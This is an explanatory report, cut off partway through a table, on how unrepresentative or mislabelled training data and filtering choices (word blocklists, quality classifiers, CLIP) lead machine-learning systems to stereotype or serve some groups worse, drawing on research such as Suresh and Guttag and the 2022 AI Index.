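# How unrepresentative training data leads machine-learning systems to stereotype and discriminate, and what the 2022 AI Index found

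## What unrepresentative data is and what harm it can do

In machine learning, developers supply examples, called training data, and the software works out a rule from them. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and phone makers to sort photographs. When some groups of people are scarce in the training data, or appear mostly in one kind of setting, the system may make more mistakes about them or repeat stereotypes about them.

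Unrepresentative data is often called "biased", a term that also covers other problems. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, follow an international standard in defining data bias as a property of the data that, if not addressed, makes a system perform better for some groups than for others. A shortage of photographs of women and a file of unfair job ratings both fit that definition, though a developer would have to repair them in quite different ways. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object to the phrase "biased data" because it treats data as a fixed object and hides the human choices that produced it.

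### How a model learns from examples

To build a system that sorts portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling", a developer collects photographs and labels each one with the correct answer. She then trains the model on only some of them. In a worked example about loans, Suresh and Guttag divide 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model during development, and 300 for a final test on records not used in training or development.

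The model is a formula containing adjustable numbers. Training software feeds a photograph into the formula, compares the output with the label and calculates a penalty for the mismatch. It then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over the training set until the average stops falling. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an early draft of their framework, Suresh and Guttag write the goal as finding the function f that minimises E[J(f(x), y)], where x is a photograph, y is its label, J is the penalty and E is the average over the training data.

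A model can have a low average error rate and still do badly on one group. Suppose 570 of the 600 training photographs show men and 30 show women, and the model gets 12 of the men and 9 of the women wrong. Its overall error rate is 21 in 600, or 3.5%, but the rate is about 2% for men and 30% for women. The difference between these two rates is the error gap. If an adjustment corrected three more photographs of men but added two mistakes on women, total errors would drop to 20. A procedure that minimizes only total errors would make that adjustment, even though it raises the women's error rate to 37%.

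### Two meanings of "representative"

The standard advice is to make training data representative, but Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of argument and conclude that it has no single precise meaning. Around 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller counted six uses, one of which was little more than praise for the data. Two of the six matter most for machine learning. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, in which every group has the same share as in the population, or it can provide coverage, meaning that it includes enough members of every group to learn from, whatever their shares.

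"Under-representation" can mean that a group has a smaller share of the data than of the people the system will serve, or that it has too few examples for a model to learn from. A sample can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset about adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 who are pregnant, so the model would probably have too few examples to be as reliable for them as for everyone else. A sample of 500 pregnant and 500 non-pregnant people would solve that problem, but anyone who assumed it was representative would wrongly conclude that half of all young adults are pregnant.

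Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, measured the trade-off on California census records in which 62.2% of people were White and 0.9% were Native American. They drew samples of 31,306 people and used each to fit a simple model that predicts income. A miniature of that size, which keeps the proportions of the full data, holds roughly 19,500 White people and 280 Native Americans. For comparison, they drew coverage samples, including one in which they picked people more often if few others in the data resembled them.

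The miniature gave almost the same overall error as the full training set of 156,532 records (a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912). The coverage sample that favoured unusual people did worse overall, at 0.8321, but it narrowed the difference between the incomes the model predicted for the two groups from 0.240 to 0.164, where zero means no difference. This alone does not show that the predictions became fairer, since the groups' actual incomes differ too. A second measure, which allows for actual income, also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, but it was already tiny. A different coverage method scored between the two samples on every measure. The experiment used a linear model with nine inputs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger systems.

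Dataset builders seem to prefer coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. They found that 61% appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to the miniature, and 9% asserted that their data was representative without giving a reason. Both ideas also require naming a population. Suresh and Guttag point out that data that mirrors Boston may misrepresent Indianapolis. Boston itself changes, so data that mirrored it thirty years ago may misrepresent it now.

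### Seven sources of harm

Problems can also arise outside sampling. Suresh and Guttag trace a system from data collection to use and identify seven sources of harm, which can overlap in a single system.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world is unequal, and accurate data records the inequality | Software that learns word meanings from text links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
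| Representation bias | The data under-represents part of the population | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse stand-in for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General-purpose language tools misread local slang and song lyrics in tweets by young people in Chicago gangs |
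| Learning bias | A design choice widens gaps between groups | Developers shrink a model, and it keeps common patterns at the expense of rare ones |
| Evaluation bias | The test data does not resemble the people who will use the system | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard face collections, so tests missed high error rates for them |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a job it does not fit | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

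The rest of this discussion concerns historical, representation and measurement bias, which come in with the training data. Suresh and Guttag call under-representation "representation bias". Label bias is a form of measurement bias in which the labels, or answers, in the data are wrong or skewed for some group.

### Under-representation, label bias and historical bias

The 2019 draft by Suresh and Guttag gives a hypothetical example. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until the data has equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. Her co-worker is building a system to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to past candidates. His system rarely recommends women, so he also adds many more examples of women, but the results don't change. More data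 helped the engineer because she had started with too few photographs of women. It didn't help her co-worker because the assessors had marked women down, and adding more of their ratings repeated the same bias.

ImageNet, the photograph collection in the table, is a real case of under-representation. A classifier trained on it was markedly worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan and India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

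Label bias can arise even when nobody makes a prejudiced judgement about the label. Many hospital models learn to predict conditions that a laboratory test would confirm, and their developers commonly count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, the training data will label more of that group's sick patients as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency department patients in Boston and Ann Arbor, matched by age, sex, complaint and urgency score. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, a test for serious infection, and 63.0% and 61.3% had a complete blood count. Black patients had troponin tests, which help detect heart attacks, more often than White patients (19.3% against 17.2%). Ann Arbor showed similar patterns. These differences are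 small, and the study measured testing rather than model errors, so it shows one way labels can become biased but doesn't establish how much harm results.

Historical bias, by contrast, can arise from data that contain no mistakes. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A perfectly representative sample of photographs of their chief executives would show 95 men in every 100 pictures, and an image search trained on it would show users much the same. Google changed its results for "CEO" to include a higher proportion of women. Whether that was right depends on what an image search is for, and Suresh and Guttag would leave the judgement to the people it affects.

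Chasalow and Levy give an older and harsher example from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, American life insurers offered African Americans two-thirds of the benefit that White customers got for the same premiums, and defended this with census figures that showed higher death rates among African Americans. Campaigners replied that figures reaching back into slavery could not predict the lives of free people, and that African Americans had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were correct. Better sampling might have settled the first argument, but it had no bearing on the second.

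Ceccon and colleagues compared how much two of these problems matter in practice by deliberately damaging training data. They used seven datasets in eight settings, and in each they either removed members of a disadvantaged group or switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on undamaged data. They mainly measured the gap between groups in how often a model correctly identifies positive cases, such as people who earn more than $50,000.

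In an income dataset, that gap between men and women began at 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women moved it to 9 points, and removing all of them moved it to 21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 21 points, and relabelling all of them produced 55. Across the eight settings, removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two, while switching all the group's favourable labels did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overrated under-representation as a cause of discrimination. The results are strong evidence against judging a dataset only by how many people it includes from each group. They are weaker evidence that wrong labels generally do more harm than under-representation, because switching every favourable label is an extreme intervention and the experiments treated the datasets' original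 labels as correct.

The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Collecting data on more people from under-represented groups helps if the labels are sound. Correcting label bias requires a better way to measure or judge the outcome. Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove historical bias, but Suresh and Guttag note that developers can sometimes counter it by deliberately sampling some groups more heavily than their share of the population. The data then no longer match the population's actual makeup.

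### Protected classes and two kinds of harm

A protected class is a group of people who share a trait that the law forbids discriminating on, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo and Sakhaee, 2022), the ethics chapter of Stanford University's AI Index 2022, uses a slightly wider term, "protected attributes", for traits that should not be grounds for a decision, for either legal or ethical reasons.

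Researchers usually sort the harm to such groups into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from a group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides it into lost opportunities and economic losses. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses anything tangible. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a social group that helps keep a harmful social hierarchy in place.

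One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. The 2019 draft by Suresh and Guttag describes a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when users search for African American names. The advertisements spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm, whether or not a lender sees them. If a lender does see them and turns an applicant down as a result, the harm is also allocative.

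An error gap can cause either kind of harm, depending on the system. In a lending system it may keep people from getting loans, and in a photo tagger it may insult them. It may also just mean that a product works badly for some of its users, which is why *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), which deals with language models, adds a separate heading for unequal performance across groups.

### Harm from absence and harm from presence

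Photograph taggers, which attach descriptive words to pictures, can harm a group both when it is missing and when it is present. Katzman and colleagues use "erasure" for a tagger's failure to recognise a group or the things that matter to it. Their examples include a system that does not tag people wearing hijabs as "person", and one that has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Training data with few pictures of such people and objects is an obvious possible cause.

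Other failures occur when a group does appear in the training data, but the model associates it with only some settings. Some taggers label female doctors as nurses, and some describe female snowboarders as men. Accurate tags can also do harm if a system tends to mention men's professions and women's looks, because the pattern repeats a stereotype.

A group can also appear too often in one kind of record. Suresh and Guttag describe a company that counts its factory workers' mistakes but watches one site more strictly than the others. The company records more mistakes at that site, which makes its workers look worse and leads managers to watch them even more closely. Collecting more of the same records would worsen this over-representation.

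Adding a group to the data does not always help it. Ceccon and colleagues tested what happens when a fifth of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels are wrong, and in six of their eight settings the gap between groups was smaller when they left the disadvantaged group out of training. Most of those differences were within the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude only that including people with bad labels often did not benefit them. Chasalow and Levy object that, even if every label were right, collecting data about people gives power to whoever holds it, and the search for representative data can bring surveillance to the people least able to refuse it. Some researchers and activists have argued for collecting less data, and a 2019 workshop on the question was titled "Please Don't Include Us".

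## How groups come to be missing from datasets or over-represented in them

Large language and image models learn mostly from material that developers copy from the web. Who appears in it depends on who publishes online, what developers collect, what they filter out and how people label the rest. Once a system is in use, how well it serves people can also change who supplies the next round of data.

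### What outsiders can measure

Developers of many commercial models do not release their training data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, audited 12 open collections of training text but had no access to the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.

Some developers publish an outline of their data sources. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the proportions OpenAI gave for GPT-3, its 2020 language model: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. OpenAI did not identify where the books came from, and it never released the Reddit-linked pages it had collected for the earlier GPT-2, so researchers study a public imitation, OpenWebText, instead.

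Even open datasets seldom record who wrote each page or who appears in each picture. Auditors have to infer this from the location of a web server, the dialect of a text or a person's appearance. The figures that follow are therefore estimates, and some are rough.

### Who writes the text

English dominates the text used to train large language models. Ngo and Sakhaee report that the training text for Gopher, a language model DeepMind described in 2021, was 99% English, and that only 7% of GPT-3's was in other languages. This imbalance matters much more for a product offered worldwide than for one sold only to English speakers.

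Within English, a fairly narrow set of people writes and selects the text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the sources that developers most often treat as good writing. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men, and fewer of them come from rural areas. Seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are American presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

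OpenWebText contains pages that received at least three upvotes on Reddit. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. These users chose the pages but mostly did not write them. One percent of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sites are British and American news outlets such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but only 17% of newsroom staff.

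### What developers collect

BookCorpus, a collection of novels and other self-published books, shows how much a convenient collection rule can matter. Its creators wanted long passages of free text, so they downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from the e-book site Smashwords. Google later used the collection to train its language model BERT. The public version was no longer available when Bandy and Vincent (2021) studied the collection for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, so they obtained the original files through a security flaw on the creators' website.

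A 2021 review of BookCorpus, a dataset of books from Smashwords, found 7,185 different books where the dataset's creators had reported 11,038. The rest were duplicates, and a few books appeared five times. Romance made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. Some of that difference may reflect changes on the site between 2014 and 2021.

Bandy and Vincent also counted books by religious subject in BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 re-creation of BookCorpus containing about 18,000 free books, because they lacked the records to do so for the original. They compared this version with the 411,826 books they found listed on Smashwords in 2021.

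| Subject | BookCorpusOpen | All listed Smashwords books |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 229 | 1,305 |
| Christianity | 154 | 2,671 |
| Buddhism | 32 | 512 |
| Judaism | 18 | 371 |
| Atheism | 18 | 175 |
| Hinduism | 12 | 261 |
| Sikhism | 0 | 15 |

Half of the religious books on the whole site are about Christianity. In the free collection, a third are about Christianity and half are about Islam. Taking only free books seems to have put Islam ahead of Christianity. The counts don't measure what the books say about a religion, since a book about Islam may have an atheist author.

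The AI Index 2022 reproduces the BookCorpusOpen figures under the name "BookCorpus" and uses them to suggest how BERT and two similar models may have picked up religious bias. The figures describe a collection that did not exist when Google trained BERT, though the explanation may still be right.

Datasets collected from the web heavily over-represent some countries. Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a set of 365 million English documents taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In a sample of 175,000 pages, servers in the United States hosted 51.3%. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. The sample therefore contained roughly 90,000 pages hosted in the United States and fewer than 30 hosted in Nigeria. The true gap is probably smaller, because many websites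 rent servers abroad.

### Word blocklists

Developers discard most raw web text because it contains a lot of pornography, abuse and computer code. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed web text for GPT-3 and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%, after filtering and removing duplicates. At that rate, even a modest difference in how filters treat two groups could considerably change their shares of the dataset.

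The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's creators removed every page that contained even one word from a list of obscenities, whatever the rest of the page said. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual topic groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that named a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that named a race or ethnicity. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

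They then estimated the dialect of each page with software that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the software classified as African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. It removed 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The removal rate for genuine African American English could be higher or lower than 42%, because the software used to identify the dialect often mislabels text. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of the C4 texts that the same software had labelled as African American English. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labelled with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the most. Many of the texts without such features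 were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

A separate test by Deas and colleagues supports the general finding. They used different software to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all 17 were less common after blocklist filtering.

Flagged pages were already scarce before the blocklist was applied, making up 0.11% of the collection, and their share fell to about 0.07% afterward. In the other general-purpose collections that Deas and colleagues audited, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, and the highest figure came from a collection with relatively little filtering. The true shares are probably lower, because the software flags too many pages.

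Much of the African American English that remains is also a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents shared eight consecutive word fragments with hip hop lyrics, though this is a fairly loose test of copying. The three speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

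### "Quality" classifiers

Other filters score whole pages instead of looking for single words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted sources from ordinary web pages, then used its scores to choose which pages to keep. The scores were based only on how closely a page resembled the trusted sources, so if a narrow group of people wrote those sources, the pages OpenAI kept could reflect the same narrow group.

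Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the good examples and random web pages as the bad ones. It distinguished the two with 92% accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data about each school's area.

Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each factor had a small effect on its own. With other factors held constant, the average score was 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than one in an entirely rural county. These factors tend to occur together, so the gap between a rich city suburb and a poor rural district is larger, but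 all the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had a stronger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. A group that writes more often about daily life, or in the first person, could receive lower scores even without any direct test of who the author is.

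Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the scores tracked any recognised standard of good writing, which makes these preferences harder to defend. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones. For answers from an English exam, the essay question predicted these scores much better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored poorly.

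The school newspapers were not a random sample, and the researchers tested only one filter. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, including some for language and toxicity, on web pages that the dialect software had classed as African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English pages lower scores on average, which made those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is evidence against blaming the choice of Wikipedia alone.

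Most of the 16 filters also scored transcripts of real conversations between African American speakers higher than tweets and hip hop lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore suggest that the dialect's share of the data may depend more on the choice of sources than on the choice of filter.

### Choosing images with CLIP

Image collections need a different kind of filter, because many pictures on the web have captions that don't describe them. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The creators of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, used CLIP to choose pictures that seemed to match their captions.

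This means that one model's training affects which data other models are trained on. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions from the web, and it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Pictures of a group drop out if CLIP scores their accurate captions too low, while stereotyped captions stay in if it scores them highly. Ngo and Sakhaee report that CLIP's biases carried over into LAION-400M.

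*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined CLIP filtering on CommonPool, a large set of web images that researchers use to compare filtering methods. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. Some of the groups it cut most heavily were already scarce in the unfiltered data. A second filter failed to remove the sexually explicit images it was meant to catch.

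The best evidence about LAION-400M itself concerns the images that remained in it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to find and classify about 200 million people in those images. The software classed 42% of them as men and 35% as women, and could not assign a single gender to the rest. It classed about 28% as White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It assigned no race or ethnicity to more than half, so most of the people it did assign one to were White.

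A classifier assigned these labels from people's appearance, so they may not match how people identify. Two human annotators who checked 648 images often disagreed with each other about race, and they disagreed with the software about as often. Such errors are too small to explain the broad imbalance, but they make the counts for smaller groups less certain.

Girrbach and colleagues also found that the images come disproportionately from some parts of the world. They conclude that LAION-400M over-represents Western culture, as ImageNet does. The audit did not include the rejected images, so it is unclear how much of this imbalance is due to CLIP and how much was already on the web.

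Some groups appear too often in one context. Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. The share of people classed as Middle Eastern was about three times as large in these images as in the whole dataset. The share of Black people was 51% higher than in the whole dataset, the share of men was 57% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower. The counts don't show whether the captions describe real events accurately, which would be historical bias, or whether websites give crime more attention when some groups are involved, which would be over-representation.

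### Who does the labelling

Filters for offensive text usually learn from examples that people have labelled, so the annotators' judgments also affect whose writing gets removed. Ngo and Sakhaee note that annotators are more likely to mislabel African American English as toxic. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the attitudes of conservative White women among the annotators. These women tended to rate African American dialects as more toxic. When developers use a detector like this to clean web text, the biased labels it learned from cause African American English to be under-represented in the cleaned dataset.

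Hiring annotators from the group concerned is sensible, but they may not agree either. The three speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues mostly agreed on whether a text had features of African American English, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a text reinforced a stereotype. Developers who rely on a handful of annotators may build a filter that reflects those individuals' views more than their community's.

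### When badly served users leave

Many services retrain their models on data from current users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how this can shrink a group's share of the data over time. If a speech recogniser works badly for a group, its members are more likely to stop using it. Those who leave supply no more recordings, so the next version learns less about how the group speaks and may work even worse for those who remain.

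Their model tracks the expected number of users in each group from one round of training to the next:

λ(next) = λ(now) × ν(R) + b

Here λ is the number of users in the group, R is the average penalty for the model's mistakes on them, ν(R) is the fraction who stay, and b is the number of newcomers. The group's share of the new training data is its λ divided by the total for all groups.

Suppose R is a group's error rate and that fraction of its users leaves each round, so the fraction who stay is ν(R) = 1 − R. If the error rate stays constant, the group settles at b/R users, where b is the number of newcomers per round. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 10% error rate would settle at 10,000 users, and one with a 20% error rate at 5,000. The first group would then supply two-thirds of the data and the second one-third. Retraining on that data can widen the error gap, because minimising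 average error favours the larger group.

A system that treats two groups equally at first can still come to favor one of them. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in one group wants the answer 1, everyone in the other wants −1, and the system must give everyone the same answer. The penalty R is the squared distance between that answer and the one a user wants, and a fraction e^(−R) of users stay. When the groups are the same size, the best answer is 0, which serves both equally well. But if chance gives one group 51% of the users, the best answer moves to 0.02, slightly more people in that group stay, and its share rises to about 51.1%. The imbalance grows by about a tenth per round at first, and the system ends up serving one group at the expense of the other.

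Hashimoto and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a classifier for two groups of equal size. One rule worked well for both groups, but the best rule for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Random variation eventually upset the balance between the groups. In most runs, accuracy for one group was falling quickly after 300 rounds, and in their illustration that group had almost vanished from the data after 500.

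A developer who watched only the overall accuracy might miss this. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve while the group shrinks, because its members count for less in the average.

The evidence from people is less direct. Hashimoto and colleagues built simple autocomplete systems from tweets in African American and standard American English, varying the share of each. 1,000 online workers used the systems to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, then said whether they would keep using them. Under ordinary training, about 70% of those retyping African American English tweets said they would. A training method that gives extra weight to the examples a system handles worst raised this to 85%, but slightly lowered the share among those retyping standard American English tweets.

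The researchers used these answers in their formula to project user numbers over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and nobody actually left a service. The study shows that the loop is plausible where people are free to leave, but not how often or how quickly it happens.

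## Why too few examples raise a group's error rate, and when adding more helps

A model trained on few examples of a group makes imprecise estimates about that group. If it also applies one rule to everybody, training will fit that rule mainly to the majority. Both problems raise the underrepresented group's error rate. Collecting more data reduces the imprecision, but it may do little to make the shared rule fit that group.

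Suppose a lender has records of 900 borrowers from one group and 100 from another, and 20% of people in each group default on their loans. Samples of those sizes will usually show a default rate between 17% and 23% for the larger group, and between 12% and 28% for the smaller one. The smaller group's range is about three times as wide because it has a ninth as many records, and uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The lender will tend to misjudge the smaller group by more, but the error could make its members look either riskier or safer than they are.

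### Splitting an error gap into parts

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this imprecision from other causes of an error gap. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. They call the answer that most of these models give about a person the "main prediction", and compare it with the best possible prediction, which requires knowing how often people with the same recorded details had each outcome. A group's expected error is then the sum of three parts.

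| Part | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that even the best possible prediction makes, because the recorded details do not settle the outcome | Recording more details about each person |
| Model bias | Error from the main prediction differing from the best possible one | A more flexible kind of model |
| Variance | Error from individual models straying from the main prediction because their samples differed | More examples, especially from the scarce group |

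"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. For yes-or-no predictions, variance is subtracted where the main prediction is worse than the best one, because a model that departs from the main prediction then gives the better answer. The noise term needs a similar adjustment.

If N, B and V stand for a group's noise, model bias and variance, the error gap between groups 0 and 1 is

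gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Some gaps will remain however much data is added. The best possible predictor has no model bias and no variance, so its error gap is the difference in noise between groups. To close that gap without recording new kinds of information, a developer would have to make predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to defend in medicine, where it means making more mistakes about patients.

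They tried the method on census records of 32,561 people, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 without using sex as an input. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. It also misclassified 11% of the lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3% of the lower-earning women. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between women and men in the share of high earners missed shrank by 40%. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in high earners missed and 8 points in lower earners misclassified.

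Noise may explain some of what remains. One estimate put the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. But noise is hard to estimate, and another method gave overlapping ranges.

The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help, which would mean recording more about each person instead of adding more people to the data.

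In the researchers' hospital data, a group's size was a poor guide to the model's error rate for that group. The model predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, 71% of them White. It was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data. Black patients died at nearly the same rate as Hispanic patients (10.9% against 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. In a third test, on book reviews, a model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women than for books by men. The researchers projected that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender could close this gap entirely.

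### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a clinic predicts who has a disease from a blood measurement that runs from 0 to 100. It has two groups of patients, and every value is equally common in both. In the larger group, everyone above 50 is ill, but in the smaller group, only people above 70 are. The training data covers 900 patients from the larger group and 100 from the smaller one, and the model has to use the same cut-off for both groups.

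A cut-off of 50 classifies everyone in the larger group correctly but misclassifies 20 people in the smaller group, the healthy patients who score between 50 and 70. Raising the cut-off to 51 would correct one of those 20 mistakes but miss nine ill patients in the larger group. Each further one-point increase would also correct one mistake and add nine, so a procedure that minimises total errors keeps the cut-off at 50. The overall error rate is then 2%, with 0% in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one.

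With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the best cut-off would still be 50, and the smaller group's error rate would still be 20%. In Chen and colleagues' terms, all of that error is model bias.

Changing the proportions can help the smaller group, but at a price. With 500 patients from each group, every cut-off from 50 to 70 produces the same 100 errors, so the clinic could choose 60 and give both groups an error rate of 10%. Among the clinic's actual patients, nine-tenths of whom belong to the larger group, that cut-off would be wrong for 100 people in every 1,000 instead of 20. (Real data is rarely this tidy, and the best cut-off usually shifts gradually as the proportions change.)

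A model with two cut-offs would make no mistakes. But it would need each patient's group, or something closely related to it, as an input, and it would have to learn each cut-off from fewer patients. Learning from fewer patients can increase errors. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

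### How many examples each group should get

In most real tasks, some of what a model learns about one group carries over to the others and some does not. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a formula for a group's loss, meaning the average penalty for the model's mistakes on its members:

loss ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, but examples from any group reduce the second. The last term, δ, is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink, and σ and τ set how large they are initially.

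Suppose a model predicts salaries in two groups where each year of experience adds the same amount to pay, but starting pay differs. Records from both groups help estimate how much a year of experience adds, but only a group's own records help estimate its starting pay. For a linear model of this kind with a squared penalty, Rolf and colleagues show that the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, so p is 1.

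The formula lets a developer work out the best mix of examples. Suppose she can afford n examples in total, and each group makes up a share γ_g of the population. She wants the lowest average loss across that population, and σ is the same for every group. Since n is fixed, the second and third terms do not depend on the mix. She only has to minimise the sum, over all groups, of

γ_g × n_g^(−p)

One more example from a group lowers this sum by about p × γ_g / n_g^(p+1). If that figure is higher for one group than for another, she can lower the average loss by swapping an example of the second group for one of the first. She has found the best mix when the figure is equal for all groups. That requires n_g^(p+1) to be proportional to γ_g, which is the same as

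n_g ∝ γ_g^(1/(1+p))

If p is 1/2, the exponent is 2/3. For groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, the formula gives 0.932 and 0.215, so the smaller group should supply 0.215/1.147 of the sample, or about 19%. If p is 1, the smaller group should supply 25%. A group that is harder to learn, with a larger σ, should supply a larger share.

The next table shows this calculation for a sample of 1,000, with p = 1/2 and σ = 1. It includes only the part of the loss that depends on the mix.

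| Smaller group's share of the sample | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the population | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 19%, the best average | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 50%, equal numbers | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Moving from 10% to 19% cuts the smaller group's loss by more than a quarter but lowers the average by only 3%.

Rolf and colleagues prove that, when σ and p in the formula are the same for all groups, any group smaller than an equal share of the population should supply at least its population share of the sample, even if the only goal is to improve average performance. This weakens the argument, sometimes made in defence of lopsided data, that a small group hardly affects overall performance.

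### How well the formula fits real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, each divided into two groups, and let the exponents differ between groups.

| Data | What the model predicts | Groups | Fitted p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from CIFAR, a standard image collection | Whether the subject moves by air or by land | Animals; vehicles | 0.47; 0.54 |
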